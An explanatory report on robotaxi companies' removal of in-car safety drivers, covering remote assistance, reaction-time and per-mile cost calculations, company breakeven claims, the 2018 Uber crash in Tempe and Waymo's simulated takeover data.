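# The removal of safety drivers from robotaxis: cost, lethal risk and human oversight

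## What does a safety driver do, and what replaces one?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had 3,000 of them in February 2026, with about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Tesla and the Amazon subsidiary Zoox also run robotaxi services, and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was Waymo's main rival for some years.

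These companies first put a trained employee, the safety driver, behind the wheel of every car to watch the road and take over when needed. They later moved towards driverless operation, which means driving on public roads with no company employee in the car. People still work on those trips, mostly from desks in other cities, but what they can do for a moving car is very different from what a person with a brake pedal can do.

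### The software and its limits

Much of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering body SAE International. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) review its definitions in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*. The driving task covers steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying what is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres and making the car noticeable to others. The standard grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, at Level 3 or above. Below Level 3, a human driver must still do part of the driving.

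A driving system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is approved to drive: the places, speeds, weather and hours. A company might approve its cars for dry city streets but keep them off the road in snow.

*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes two fallbacks for when the system can no longer handle the driving. A safety driver can take the wheel, or the software can bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. The software can often resume the trip from there, but sometimes it can't, and the car sits in the road until somebody helps.

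### From the driver's seat to the desk

A **safety driver** has an ordinary steering wheel and pedals and can use them at any time without permission. The car starts braking as soon as the driver reacts, whether or not the software has registered a problem. Engineers call this takeover a disengagement, and they use the same word when the system hands back control. Many disengagements are routine rather than responses to danger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates testing in the state, complained in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that routine deactivations were over-reported. It preferred reports of safety-relevant cases, in which a test driver took over or stepped in after a system failure. The draft rules in the DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026) describe a person aboard who monitors the car and acts as its fallback.

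A **safety monitor** is also an employee in the car, often in the passenger seat, who can stop it but may not be able to steer it. The monitor still acts on their own initiative. A good stop button may be nearly as quick as a pedal, but a monitor without steering cannot swerve or move the car from where it has stopped. The terms for these roles are inconsistent. Shi and colleagues note that J3016 allows a "remote driver" to sit inside the vehicle, provided the person is out of the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls. Several other bodies define a remote driver as someone outside the vehicle.

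With a **chase car**, the employee follows the robotaxi in a second vehicle. Tesla appeared to do this in Austin after taking monitors out of some cars, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, which cites the news site Electrek. The employee sees the traffic directly, though the robotaxi blocks part of the view ahead, and can decide alone that something is wrong. Stopping the robotaxi requires a radio link with a stop command. Without one, the employee can only help after an incident.

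**Remote driving** is direct control of steering and speed by a person elsewhere. Hans and Walter stress that a remote driver can take over while the car is moving, for example ahead of a stretch of road that the software cannot handle. Hans works for Vay, a Berlin company that provides remote driving, so their preference for it deserves slightly less weight. American robotaxi companies allow far less, according to letters they sent in early 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven firms about their remote staff. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) ruled out all remote driving at the driverless-truck company Aurora. Tesla's policy director, Karen Steakley, wrote that remote staff may take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and with the software limiting them to 10 mph. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, described a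 tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, which nobody had yet used outside training. Both tools are for moving a stopped car, so neither gives remote staff a way to stop one travelling at 30 mph.

**Remote assistance** is advice from a person elsewhere, usually given at the car's request, which the software may use or reject. Under the J3016 definition, its purpose is to help the trip continue when the system meets a situation it cannot manage, not to prevent crashes. According to McNamara, Waymo's agents answer requests but do not continuously watch any car, and the requests are not meant for real-time collision avoidance. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software resolves most of its questions before the agent replies. Zoox's general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, wrote that its staff do monitor the fleet, but that they too are not involved until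 a request arrives.

Hans and Walter argue that remote assistance works only once the car has stopped. That seems too strict for Waymo, whose software keeps driving while it waits for a remote assistant's answer, but in both accounts the software does the braking.

Remote intervention, a category that Shi and colleagues report, is a partial exception. A person elsewhere overrides the system without driving, for example by ordering a safe stop. Such an order could in principle prevent a crash, but only if somebody were watching that car at that moment, and Waymo's agents are not doing so.

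The last form of supervision is **review after the event**. Waymo logs every exchange between an agent and a car. Tesla audits a selection of its remote sessions each week, and Aurora's safety staff analyse any crash that happens during a remote session. The company or a regulator initiates these reviews, on a timescale of days or months. Reviewers can change the next version of the software but not the outcome of the trip they are studying.

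### A pedestrian 30 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, or about 13 metres a second, when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead and the software does nothing. Suppose also, using round numbers, that an alert safety driver with a foot over the brake needs one second to react, and that the car then slows at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The car travels about 13 metres before braking starts and another 13 before it stops, about 4 metres short of the pedestrian.

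Only the delay changes in the table. The remote driver's delay is 1.3 seconds, which is the alert driver's one second plus the 150 milliseconds each way that McNamara gave for Waymo's American centres. The remote assistant's delay is three seconds, an assumed value for "a matter of seconds".

| Who responds | Delay | Distance before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert safety driver | 1 s | 13 m | Stops about 4 m short |
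| Remote driver already watching this car | 1.3 s | 17 m | Hits at about 4 mph |
| Slower safety driver | 1.5 s | 20 m | Hits at about 14 mph |
| Remote assistant | 3 s | 40 m | Passes the spot at 30 mph before any answer |

Half a second of inattention can turn a near miss into a collision, so a safety driver's usefulness depends on staying attentive. A remote driver with a good connection who was watching this particular car would do fairly well on these numbers, so signal delay does not rule out remote help. However, a video feed shows less than a windscreen, and connections drop. Neither Waymo nor Tesla has a remote driver watching each car. Tesla's remote staff watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it.

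The row for the remote assistant is also generous, because it assumes that the software sends a request the instant the pedestrian appears. But the software should brake without asking if it has detected the pedestrian, and nothing triggers a request if it hasn't. The remote worker can't help in either case, even with a faster network.

Most collisions develop within a second or two, so only a person in the car, or possibly one beside it with a stop command, can step in. Without a safety driver, the car relies on the software's own braking. That may well be a good replacement, since software does not get bored or look at a phone, but the safety driver was there to catch the mistakes of that same software.

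Slower hazards, such as a flooded street or a stopped school bus, can leave time for the car to consult a remote worker, whose answer can affect what the car does. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The software's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the violation.

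### What it means to delegate a lethal risk

For robotaxis, delegating a lethal risk means letting a system act where its error can kill and no person can veto the action in time. By that definition, removing the safety driver delegates the risk, even if the company adds remote assistants.

No person now decides whether a particular car should brake for a particular pedestrian, but people still make decisions that set the odds of a death over millions of miles. Engineers write and test the software. Managers approve each release, usually based on a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They also decide where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive, and how many cars to run. Nalevanko wrote that Zoox will reduce the number of robotaxis available if its remote staff are too busy, which is a human decision about how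 much risk to run.

Losing that veto matters more on a road than in most places where companies use software. If a customer-service program wrongly refuses a refund, late review is tolerable, because a supervisor can find the mistake in next week's sample and pay the money, leaving the customer roughly where they should have been. After a fatal crash, the company can fix the software and compensate the family, but it can't help the person who died. A check can prevent such a death only if it happens before or during the manoeuvre.

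That makes robotaxis a good test of the common reassurance that firms will drop human review for minor, reversible decisions and keep it where the stakes are high. Companies removed the safety driver, which should have been among the last human checks to go if the reassurance is right.

A company might remove the safety driver because it could not afford the wages, or because it had good evidence that the driver no longer prevented much harm. It might also have both reasons and cite the more presentable one. The removal alone doesn't show which explanation is right. That requires evidence on what drivers cost, what harm they prevented, and what each company knew when it removed them.

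### The baseline death rate

Judging that harm requires a figure for ordinary driving to compare it with. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). The 2025 rate is based on an estimated 36,640 deaths, which include anyone who died within 30 days of a crash on a public road, whether or not they were in a vehicle.

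Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), citing the agency, gives a newer rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, with 16,750 deaths. The full-year rate of 1.10 is a more reliable baseline because the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second. In 2025 it was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

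The national traffic death rate is a rough measure for judging robotaxis because it mixes rural highways with city streets and drunk drivers with sober ones. It also varies a lot by state. For 2025, NHTSA estimates 1.11 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in California, 1.21 in Texas and 1.50 in Arizona.

The rate works out to one death per 91 million miles. A safety driver who covered 40,000 miles a year, a guess at a full-time job in city traffic, would need about 2,300 years to drive that far. A company has to pay for every hour of driving to have someone in the seat during the rare hour when a person might otherwise die.

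## What did the safety driver cost, and was that the main barrier to scale?

A company pays a safety driver for every hour the car is out, but passengers pay only for the miles they ride. Comparing the driver's cost with a taxi fare therefore requires converting the hourly cost into a cost per paid mile (a mile driven with a paying passenger).

### From an hourly wage to a cost per mile

The conversion takes one line:

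Labour cost per paid mile = hourly cost of one worker × workers per car ÷ (average speed × paid share of miles)

Suppose a safety driver costs $30 an hour, the car averages 15 mph, and 60% of its miles are paid. The car covers 9 paid miles an hour, so the driver costs $30 ÷ 9, or $3.33, per paid mile.

The real inputs look slightly worse for the company. Transdev's *Autonomous Vehicle Operator* (2025), a job advert for operators of Waymo's cars in West Los Angeles, offered a starting wage of $28 an hour. ZipRecruiter (2026) estimates a national average of $23.91 for such work. Neither figure includes the payroll taxes, insurance and leave an employer also pays for. If these add 25%, which is an assumption, an operator on Transdev's starting wage costs $35 an hour.

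A better source for the paid share is Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, which analyses the 86 million miles that Waymo reported to a California regulator for August 2023 to December 2025. The cars had a passenger aboard for 53.6% of those miles, and for 55% to 57% since mid-2025. A few of those passengers ride free, and Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, an unofficial summary of the state filings, shows a fare on about 96% of trips in 2025. Together these figures put the paid share near 54%, or about 8 paid miles an hour at the assumed speed of 15 mph.

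| Staffing | Round inputs: $30 an hour, 9 paid miles | Adjusted inputs: $35 an hour, 8 paid miles |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers per car | $6.67 | $8.75 |
| One safety driver per car | $3.33 | $4.38 |
| One remote assistant per 10 cars | $0.33 | $0.44 |
| One remote assistant per 40 cars | $0.08 | $0.11 |
| One remote assistant per 100 cars | $0.03 | $0.04 |

Carrier Management (2022) reported that many start-ups had remote supervisors watching their cars as well as safety drivers sitting in them, so test fleets of that period often needed more than one worker per car. The top row's two full workers per car is probably the upper end, since one supervisor could cover several cars.

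Both columns probably understate the cost of a safety driver, because the driver is also paid while the car is parked. Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars waited about 18 minutes between passenger trips at the end of 2025. They also drove about 2.8 empty miles per trip, which implies a ride of about 3.6 miles if 56% of all miles carried a passenger. If the ride averages 15 mph, each cycle takes about 32 minutes, and the car covers fewer than 7 passenger miles an hour. A new service carries passengers for an even smaller share of its miles. In Waymo's first month of commercial service in California, that share was only 36%. At that share and 15 mph, even a driver who costs $30 an hour adds $5.56 per passenger mile.

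### A taxi's labour cost plus the technology

Ride-hail fares leave little room for costs like these. *Like Uber or Like Buses?* (2026), a study of air taxis, found that Uber fares between Los Angeles airport and places 15 to 35 miles away averaged $1.92 to $3.90 a mile. An analyst quoted in CoMotion's *If Robotaxis Get This Cheap, Why Own a Car?* estimates $2 to $3 a mile for UberX, Uber's standard service, before tips. Short city rides usually cost more per mile than airport runs, so the fairest comparison might be with fares near the top of these ranges. Even so, the cost of the safety driver alone would use up a fare of $3 a mile.

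Uber can operate at these prices because its drivers supply their own cars and bear much of the cost of waiting time. A robotaxi company with a safety driver aboard pays an hourly employee and also has to buy the car, sensors and computers. It therefore has the labour cost of a taxi plus the cost of the technology meant to replace that labour.

Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019) reported a claim by General Motors, Cruise's parent company, that ride-hailing cost about $3 a mile, mostly for the driver, and would cost about $1 without one. GM was promoting Cruise at the time, so the $1 figure deserves some suspicion, but the claim shows that the business plan already depended on removing the driver.

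Investors added to the pressure. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the argument that safety drivers require one worker per car and present "problematic optics for the next round of fund-raising". By September 2022, Mike Wagner, who ran the safety consultancy Edge Case Research, had told Carrier Management that the industry had two years to succeed or disappear.

### Why the first ten cars matter most

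With the round inputs, replacing one safety driver per car with one remote assistant per 10 cars saves $3.00 per paid mile. Having each assistant cover 40 cars instead of 10 saves another 25 cents, and going from 40 to 100 saves 5 cents more. The savings shrink because a fixed wage is divided by the number of cars, so the first step leaves only a tenth of the original cost to save.

*Estimating the energy impact of electric, autonomous taxis* (Nunes, Huh and colleagues, 2021) models robotaxi fares in one city and finds the same pattern. The fare falls from $2.24 a mile at a "technological maturity" of 5 to $1.79 at 10, $1.52 at 25 and $1.42 at 50. The paper's table doesn't label these settings, but they are very likely the number of cars per overseer. The fares match $1.33 plus $4.50 divided by the setting to within about a cent, as they would if the cars shared the cost of one overseer's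 wage. Extending that formula to one overseer per car, a case outside the table, gives a fare of about $5.83 a mile, compared with $3.55 for the conventional taxi in the model.

Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston reached a similar result from different evidence in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (2024). They observed working robotaxi services, interviewed 27 experts on operations and regulation, and built up costs from individual jobs. They found that costs were highly sensitive to staffing when each worker covered few vehicles, and that companies reached economies of scale fairly quickly.

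Moving the driver to a desk saves little unless that person covers several cars. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that with one remote operator per car, the only cost advantage is the lower wage from outsourcing. Halving the $30 wage would still leave a labor cost of $1.67 per paid mile, five times that of one assistant at full wage shared by 10 cars.

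The same paper estimates that about 19,000 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if a car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. The 397 hours come from Waymo's disengagement rate in 2018 testing, which is a poor measure of how often a commercial robotaxi needs help. More importantly, the estimate assumes that requests arrive at different times. The paper also considers an emergency that produces 147,000 requests at once, far more than those operators could answer.

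The claim that cost pressure pushes firms to strip out human oversight is much stronger for safety drivers than for remote assistants. The pressure to remove the safety driver was enormous, but going from 40 cars per remote assistant to 100 saves under 2% of a $3 fare. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 32,000 paid miles a year, would still save about $4.8 million a year, but a company that thins its remote staff that far can't plausibly argue that its survival depends on the saving.

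### The costs that stay behind

The table below compares the cost of the safety driver with the other costs of running a car. It assumes 60,000 miles a year, of which about 32,000 are paid. The vehicle's price and lifespan and the depot costs are illustrative guesses. The insurance figure comes from a model by Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez of MIT. The charging cost assumes the car uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile, close to the figure for the electric taxi in the model by Nunes and colleagues. It also assumes electricity costs 28 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price *Like Uber or Like Buses?* uses for its aircraft.

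| Cost | Assumption | Per paid mile |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | $35 an hour | $4.38 |
| Vehicle and sensors | $100,000, spread over five years | $0.63 |
| Cleaning, repairs and depot staff | $40 a day | $0.46 |
| Insurance | $9,600 a year | $0.30 |
| Charging | 0.3 kWh a mile at $0.28 | $0.16 |
| Remote assistance | One assistant per 40 cars | $0.11 |

The total is about $5.90 a paid mile with a safety driver and no remote staff, and about $1.65 with remote assistance instead of the driver. On these inputs, the driver costs $140,000 per car per year, more than the assumed price of the car. The car would have to cost about $700,000 for its depreciation to match the driver's pay. At least at American wages, no plausible correction to the guesses in the other rows would make another item cost more than the driver.

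Once the driver is gone, empty miles become a leading problem because they raise every cost in the table. If the paid share of Waymo's miles rose from 54% to 65%, the $1.65 would fall by about 29 cents, more than twice the cost of remote assistance. Growth alone hasn't produced that gain. Abdelhalim found that the passenger share levelled off from mid-2025 even as the service kept expanding.

Nunes and Hernandez made a similar point before commercial robotaxi service began in San Francisco, the city they modelled. The Drive's *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis* lists the main inputs of the version they circulated first:

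- $15,000 for the car, which they admitted was "unrealistically low"
- $250,000 for a taxi medallion, the licence that a conventional San Francisco cab needs
- $9,600 a year for insurance
- $211,662 a year for remote safety oversight, or about $24 for every hour of the year

In one study, a robotaxi cost between $1.58 and $6.01 a mile, against 72 cents for a privately owned car. Remote oversight was one of the largest expenses, and economies of scale stopped at around 10 cars. This undercuts GM's calculation, which subtracts the driver's pay without adding any replacement cost.

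Nunes and Hernandez (2020) put more weight on empty cars and profit expectations in the published version of *Autonomous taxis & public health*. For a robotaxi carrying one rider to match the price of a private car, the share of its capacity in use would have to rise from 52% to 100%, and profit would have to fall from 27 cents a mile to 17. No taxi can be full all the time, so they in effect conclude that a single-rider robotaxi won't match the private car on price.

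The Drive expected supporters of the technology to object to the medallion cost, and the objection is fair because that cost belongs to the old taxi trade. The $15,000 price for the car, however, is too low. The choice of benchmark matters more than either input, because a robotaxi company can grow for years by taking passengers from taxis and Uber before it has to compete with cars that people already own.

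Nunes and colleagues compared their 2021 robotaxi with a conventional taxi and a private car. The robotaxi is cheaper than the taxi, which costs $3.55 a mile, even with only 5 cars per overseer. An operator that kept charging the taxi fare could raise its profit from 27 cents a mile to between 95 cents and $1.38. The private car, at 95 cents a mile, is cheaper than the robotaxi even without remote oversight, because about $1.33 a mile of the robotaxi fare doesn't depend on staffing.

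The labour formula also leaves out the people who clean, charge, repair and retrieve the cars. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that moving from taxis to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76% and shift the remaining jobs towards higher wages. Roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the jobs would remain, far more than the one worker per 40 cars in the remote-assistance row. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has also said that the company will still need technicians and operators, as Burleigh (2026) reported in *Fortune*. She was answering fears about job losses and had reason to stress the point, but the cost models also show that a driverless fleet needs labour.

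### What the companies have reported

The most direct evidence on the safety driver comes from WeRide, a Chinese robotaxi company that also operates in the Middle East. In October 2025 it received a permit to run a commercial service in Abu Dhabi without a safety officer in the vehicle. WeRide told investors that this allowed its fleet there to break even on unit economics, meaning that revenue from the vehicles covered the direct cost of running them. This is the company's own account, and it published no breakdown, but the claim matches what the formula predicts.

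WeRide's figures for China show how other costs come to matter more once the safety driver is gone. In its 2025 results, WeRide (2026) reported that the total cost of owning and running a robotaxi had fallen by about 38%, which it credited to cheaper parts and more efficient operation. It had also raised the number of cars per remote assistant from 10 in 2024 to 40, "making labor cost marginal" in its words. If that is accurate, another fourfold increase would save very little.

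Each trip costs less when a car's daily cost is spread over more trips. WeRide's Chinese robotaxis averaged 15 trips a day over the six months before its March 2026 results, and WeRide reported more than 21 for the second quarter. If a car's daily cost stays the same, each trip is about 29% cheaper at 21 trips than at 15. The company as a whole still makes heavy losses, according to KrASIA's *WeRide revenue surges on robotaxi growth but losses remain high*, although management said the Middle East subsidiary was profitable by itself.

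Pony.ai, another Chinese company, says its seventh-generation robotaxi broke even per vehicle in Guangzhou in November 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026. Its announcement, *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*, gives average net revenue of 338 yuan per car per day in Shenzhen, from 23 orders. ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Achieves Per-Robotaxi Profitability in China’s Two Cities* (2026) converts that to about $49. Chinese wages are lower than American ones, but so are fares. Spread over a 16-hour day, $49 would pay a safety driver about $3 an hour, even if the car, electricity and insurance were free.

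SMM's *Pony.ai Gen-7 Robotaxi Achieves Major Profitability Milestone, Targets Tripling Fleet Next Year* reported that the Guangzhou result came two weeks after the new model entered commercial service. Pony.ai had cut the cost of parts for that model by 70%, and planned to cut the cost of its self-driving equipment by another 20% for 2026. The timing suggests that expensive hardware was holding back the company's earlier cars, whatever it had already saved on labour.

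In these announcements, "breaking even" means covering only some costs. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's 7th-Generation Robotaxi Achieves Profitability in Shenzhen* lists them as depreciation, electricity, maintenance, remote assistance, insurance and ground crew. Company executive Wang Haojun said the measure excludes fixed costs, according to GMT8 Press' *Pony.ai (PONY.US)*. Those costs are large. In 2025, Pony.ai took in 116 million yuan in robotaxi revenue and made an adjusted net loss of 1.2 billion yuan, over 30% wider than the year before, according to Caixin Global's *Pony AI Achieves Per-Vehicle Profit Milestone in Two Cities* (2026). The loss is for the whole company, including its trucks and technology licensing.

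Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi*, an analyst's report, estimates Waymo's annualised revenue at $355 million at the end of February 2026, or roughly $324 a day for each of the 3,000 cars it had that month. A safety driver at $35 an hour would cost $385 for the 11 hours of daily driving assumed in the cost table. On that estimate, the car would lose money before Waymo paid for the vehicle or its electricity. One assistant shared by 40 cars would cost about $10 per car for the same hours.

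### Necessary for scale, but far from sufficient

At a fare of $3 per paid mile, the other costs in the table take about $1.55, which leaves $1.45 for a safety driver. With 8 paid miles an hour, the company could afford to pay about $11.60 an hour including overheads, but Transdev was advertising $28 before overheads. On faster roads, at an average of 30 mph, the driver's cost halves to $2.19 per paid mile, but the total is still about $3.74.

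A company with rich backers can cover such losses in a small fleet, but they increase as the fleet grows. On these inputs, each car with a safety driver loses about $93,000 a year, so 10,000 cars would lose over $900 million. Higher fares could cover the loss only if passengers paid about twice the price of an Uber. A service that has to compete with ordinary ride-hailing therefore had to remove the driver to scale.

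Removing the safety driver was not sufficient, because driverless cars still have to earn enough to pay for engineers, maps and software. On the same inputs, each car contributes about $43,000 a year towards those fixed costs. If, for illustration, a company spent $1 billion a year on them, it would need about 23,000 cars to cover them. While Cruise was still operating, an unnamed expert interviewed by the research firm Third Bridge estimated that robotaxis cost $4 to $5 a mile, against $1.50 to $2 for ride-hailing. The estimate is old and unsupported, but fixed costs spread across small fleets could easily explain why it is so much higher than $1.65.

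Analysts expect much of the later saving to come from sources other than removing the safety driver. *The road to affordable autonomous mobility*, by the consultancy McKinsey, forecasts that a robotaxi's cost per mile will fall by more than half between 2025 and 2030, with cheaper hardware and better operations among the main reasons. But the Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) argues that the high fixed cost of vehicles and digital infrastructure will leave robotaxis sharing the roads with human-driven taxis and private cars for some time.

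The safety driver was the main running cost and the main financial barrier to competing with taxis. But removing the driver required software that could do without one and, in places such as Abu Dhabi, a government's permission, so calling the driver the main barrier to scale in general goes too far. The wage bill made both urgent however good the software was, because a company saved the same $4.38 a mile whether it removed the driver too early or at the right time.

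## How much protection did safety drivers give?

Whether a company removes its safety drivers too early depends on how much harm they were preventing. In the best-known case, on the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee was in the driver's seat but did not prevent the collision. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

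### Six seconds in Tempe

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting. Its radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The software treats her as stationary |
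| 4.2 | Vehicle | It still treats her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | It predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | The predicted path changes with the label |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It treats her as stationary again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | It predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | It plans to steer around her |
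| 1.2 | Bicycle | She is fully in the car's path, and a one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's operators routinely encountered people doing so.

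Uber had deliberately limited its software's emergency braking. The software waited one second before braking hard, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software slowed the car gradually rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands.

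Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with the factory system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a reputation to protect, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

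Uber relied on the operator to make up for these gaps, but nothing alerted her when the one-second delay began. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

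An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have been enough. That estimate looks cautious, because the car was then 243 feet away and needed about 70 feet to stop, which left around 2.7 seconds to start braking.

The crash is therefore evidence of what an attentive driver could have prevented, but it does not reliably show what Uber's car would have done with nobody aboard. Uber could justify delaying the brakes only because somebody was supposed to be watching, and any company would have had to remove the delay before running the same car without a driver. Uber removed it after the crash. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

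### From two operators to one

Uber originally put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other logged events on a laptop from the passenger seat. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the logging simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise was using two people per car.

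The NTSB found that the staffing cut removed a second chance to spot a hazard and a reminder to the driver to do her job. It seems unlikely that she would have streamed television for a whole trip with a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB's formal statement of probable cause begins with the driver's failure to watch the road and does not mention the staffing cut.

Uber had a cheaper safeguard in the cameras that filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, so Uber knew about the problem before Herzberg died. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked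 away for several seconds.

Uber fairly clearly reduced human oversight to run more cars, and did so while its software still could not handle a person crossing the street mid-block. But the saving came from removing the second worker, so it isn't evidence that Uber thought the car could do without the first.

### Watching for something that almost never happens

The operator's behaviour seriously breached the rules, but it was also an extreme form of automation complacency, the common tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it seems to work. The NTSB cites studies that found this tendency in simulated industrial monitoring and in air traffic control. It also cites 1982 research by Davies and Parasuraman showing that people detect fewer failures when failures are rare. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered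 it about 50,000 times.

In Waymo's tests, safety drivers rarely had to take over to prevent a collision. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) analysed 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators aboard. It identified 27 takeovers that prevented some kind of contact, or one every 226,000 miles. A driver covering 40,000 miles a year, the figure assumed earlier for a full-time job, would make one such takeover about every five and a half years and would have to stay alert for all the driving hours in between.

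Better software therefore reduces the driver's value in two ways, because there are fewer dangerous failures to catch and a complacent driver catches a smaller share of them. Suppose an improvement cuts dangerous failures by 90%, and drivers who used to catch 80% of them become complacent and catch only 40%. The drivers would then prevent 5% as much harm as before, for the same wages. An inattentive driver may add little protection, and Tesla's robotaxis have also crashed with monitors aboard.

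### What Waymo's drivers prevented

To find those 27 takeovers, Waymo had to work out what each car would have done if its operator had left it alone. Schwall and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, describe the process:

1. Waymo takes the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with its sensor recordings. It runs them through the software version that the car was using and computes the path the car would have followed.
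2. It checks whether that path overlaps the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it does, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the model still produces contact, Waymo estimates the risk of injury from the speed, the angle and the type of object.

The third step prevents false collisions. Suppose a robotaxi starts slowing for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never had to brake, so a simple replay would show that driver hitting the slower, simulated robotaxi, even though most drivers would have slowed down too.

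The full dataset, which includes 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020, contains 47 contacts:

| Estimated severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of a minor injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of a minor injury, airbag deployed or expected to | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury expected | 0 | 0 |

Safety drivers completely avoided 27 of the 29 simulated events, and the other two happened in a milder form despite the takeover. The drivers seem to have helped most in the most serious collisions. Excluding one actual airbag crash that happened in driverless operation, the table lists 16 collisions with a meaningful risk of injury, and safety drivers avoided or softened 13 of them.

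Safety drivers mostly protected the car from other people's mistakes. In one simulated crash, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign, and the software braked from 44 mph to 31 mph before the impact. All five simulated crashes serious enough to set off airbags began with another driver breaking a road rule. In six of the milder simulated crashes, the Waymo car was changing lanes or turning across another vehicle. So, at least on these roads, Waymo's operators rarely had to rescue the car from blunders like the one in Tempe. They more often drove defensively where the software had not been quick or cautious enough.

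The simulation gives each road user one fixed response, whereas a real driver might react sooner or be looking at a phone. As a result, some of the 29 contacts might never have happened, and some takeovers that Waymo classed as harmless might have prevented a crash. The simulation also covers only the few seconds after a takeover and ignores any second collision that follows the first. Waymo built the behaviour models itself and keeps them private, so outsiders cannot check how much the count depends on them.

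The results also do not apply to every safety driver. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, enforced strict phone rules and monitored them for drowsiness. Avoiding or softening 13 of 16 collisions is therefore probably near the upper end of what safety drivers achieve. Uber's operators had three weeks of training, and supervisors seldom checked whether they followed the company's phone policy.

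### What disengagement counts can show

Schwall and colleagues found that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. If 27 did lead to simulated contact, Waymo must have had more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles on average. Counting each one as a near miss would overstate the danger about a thousandfold.

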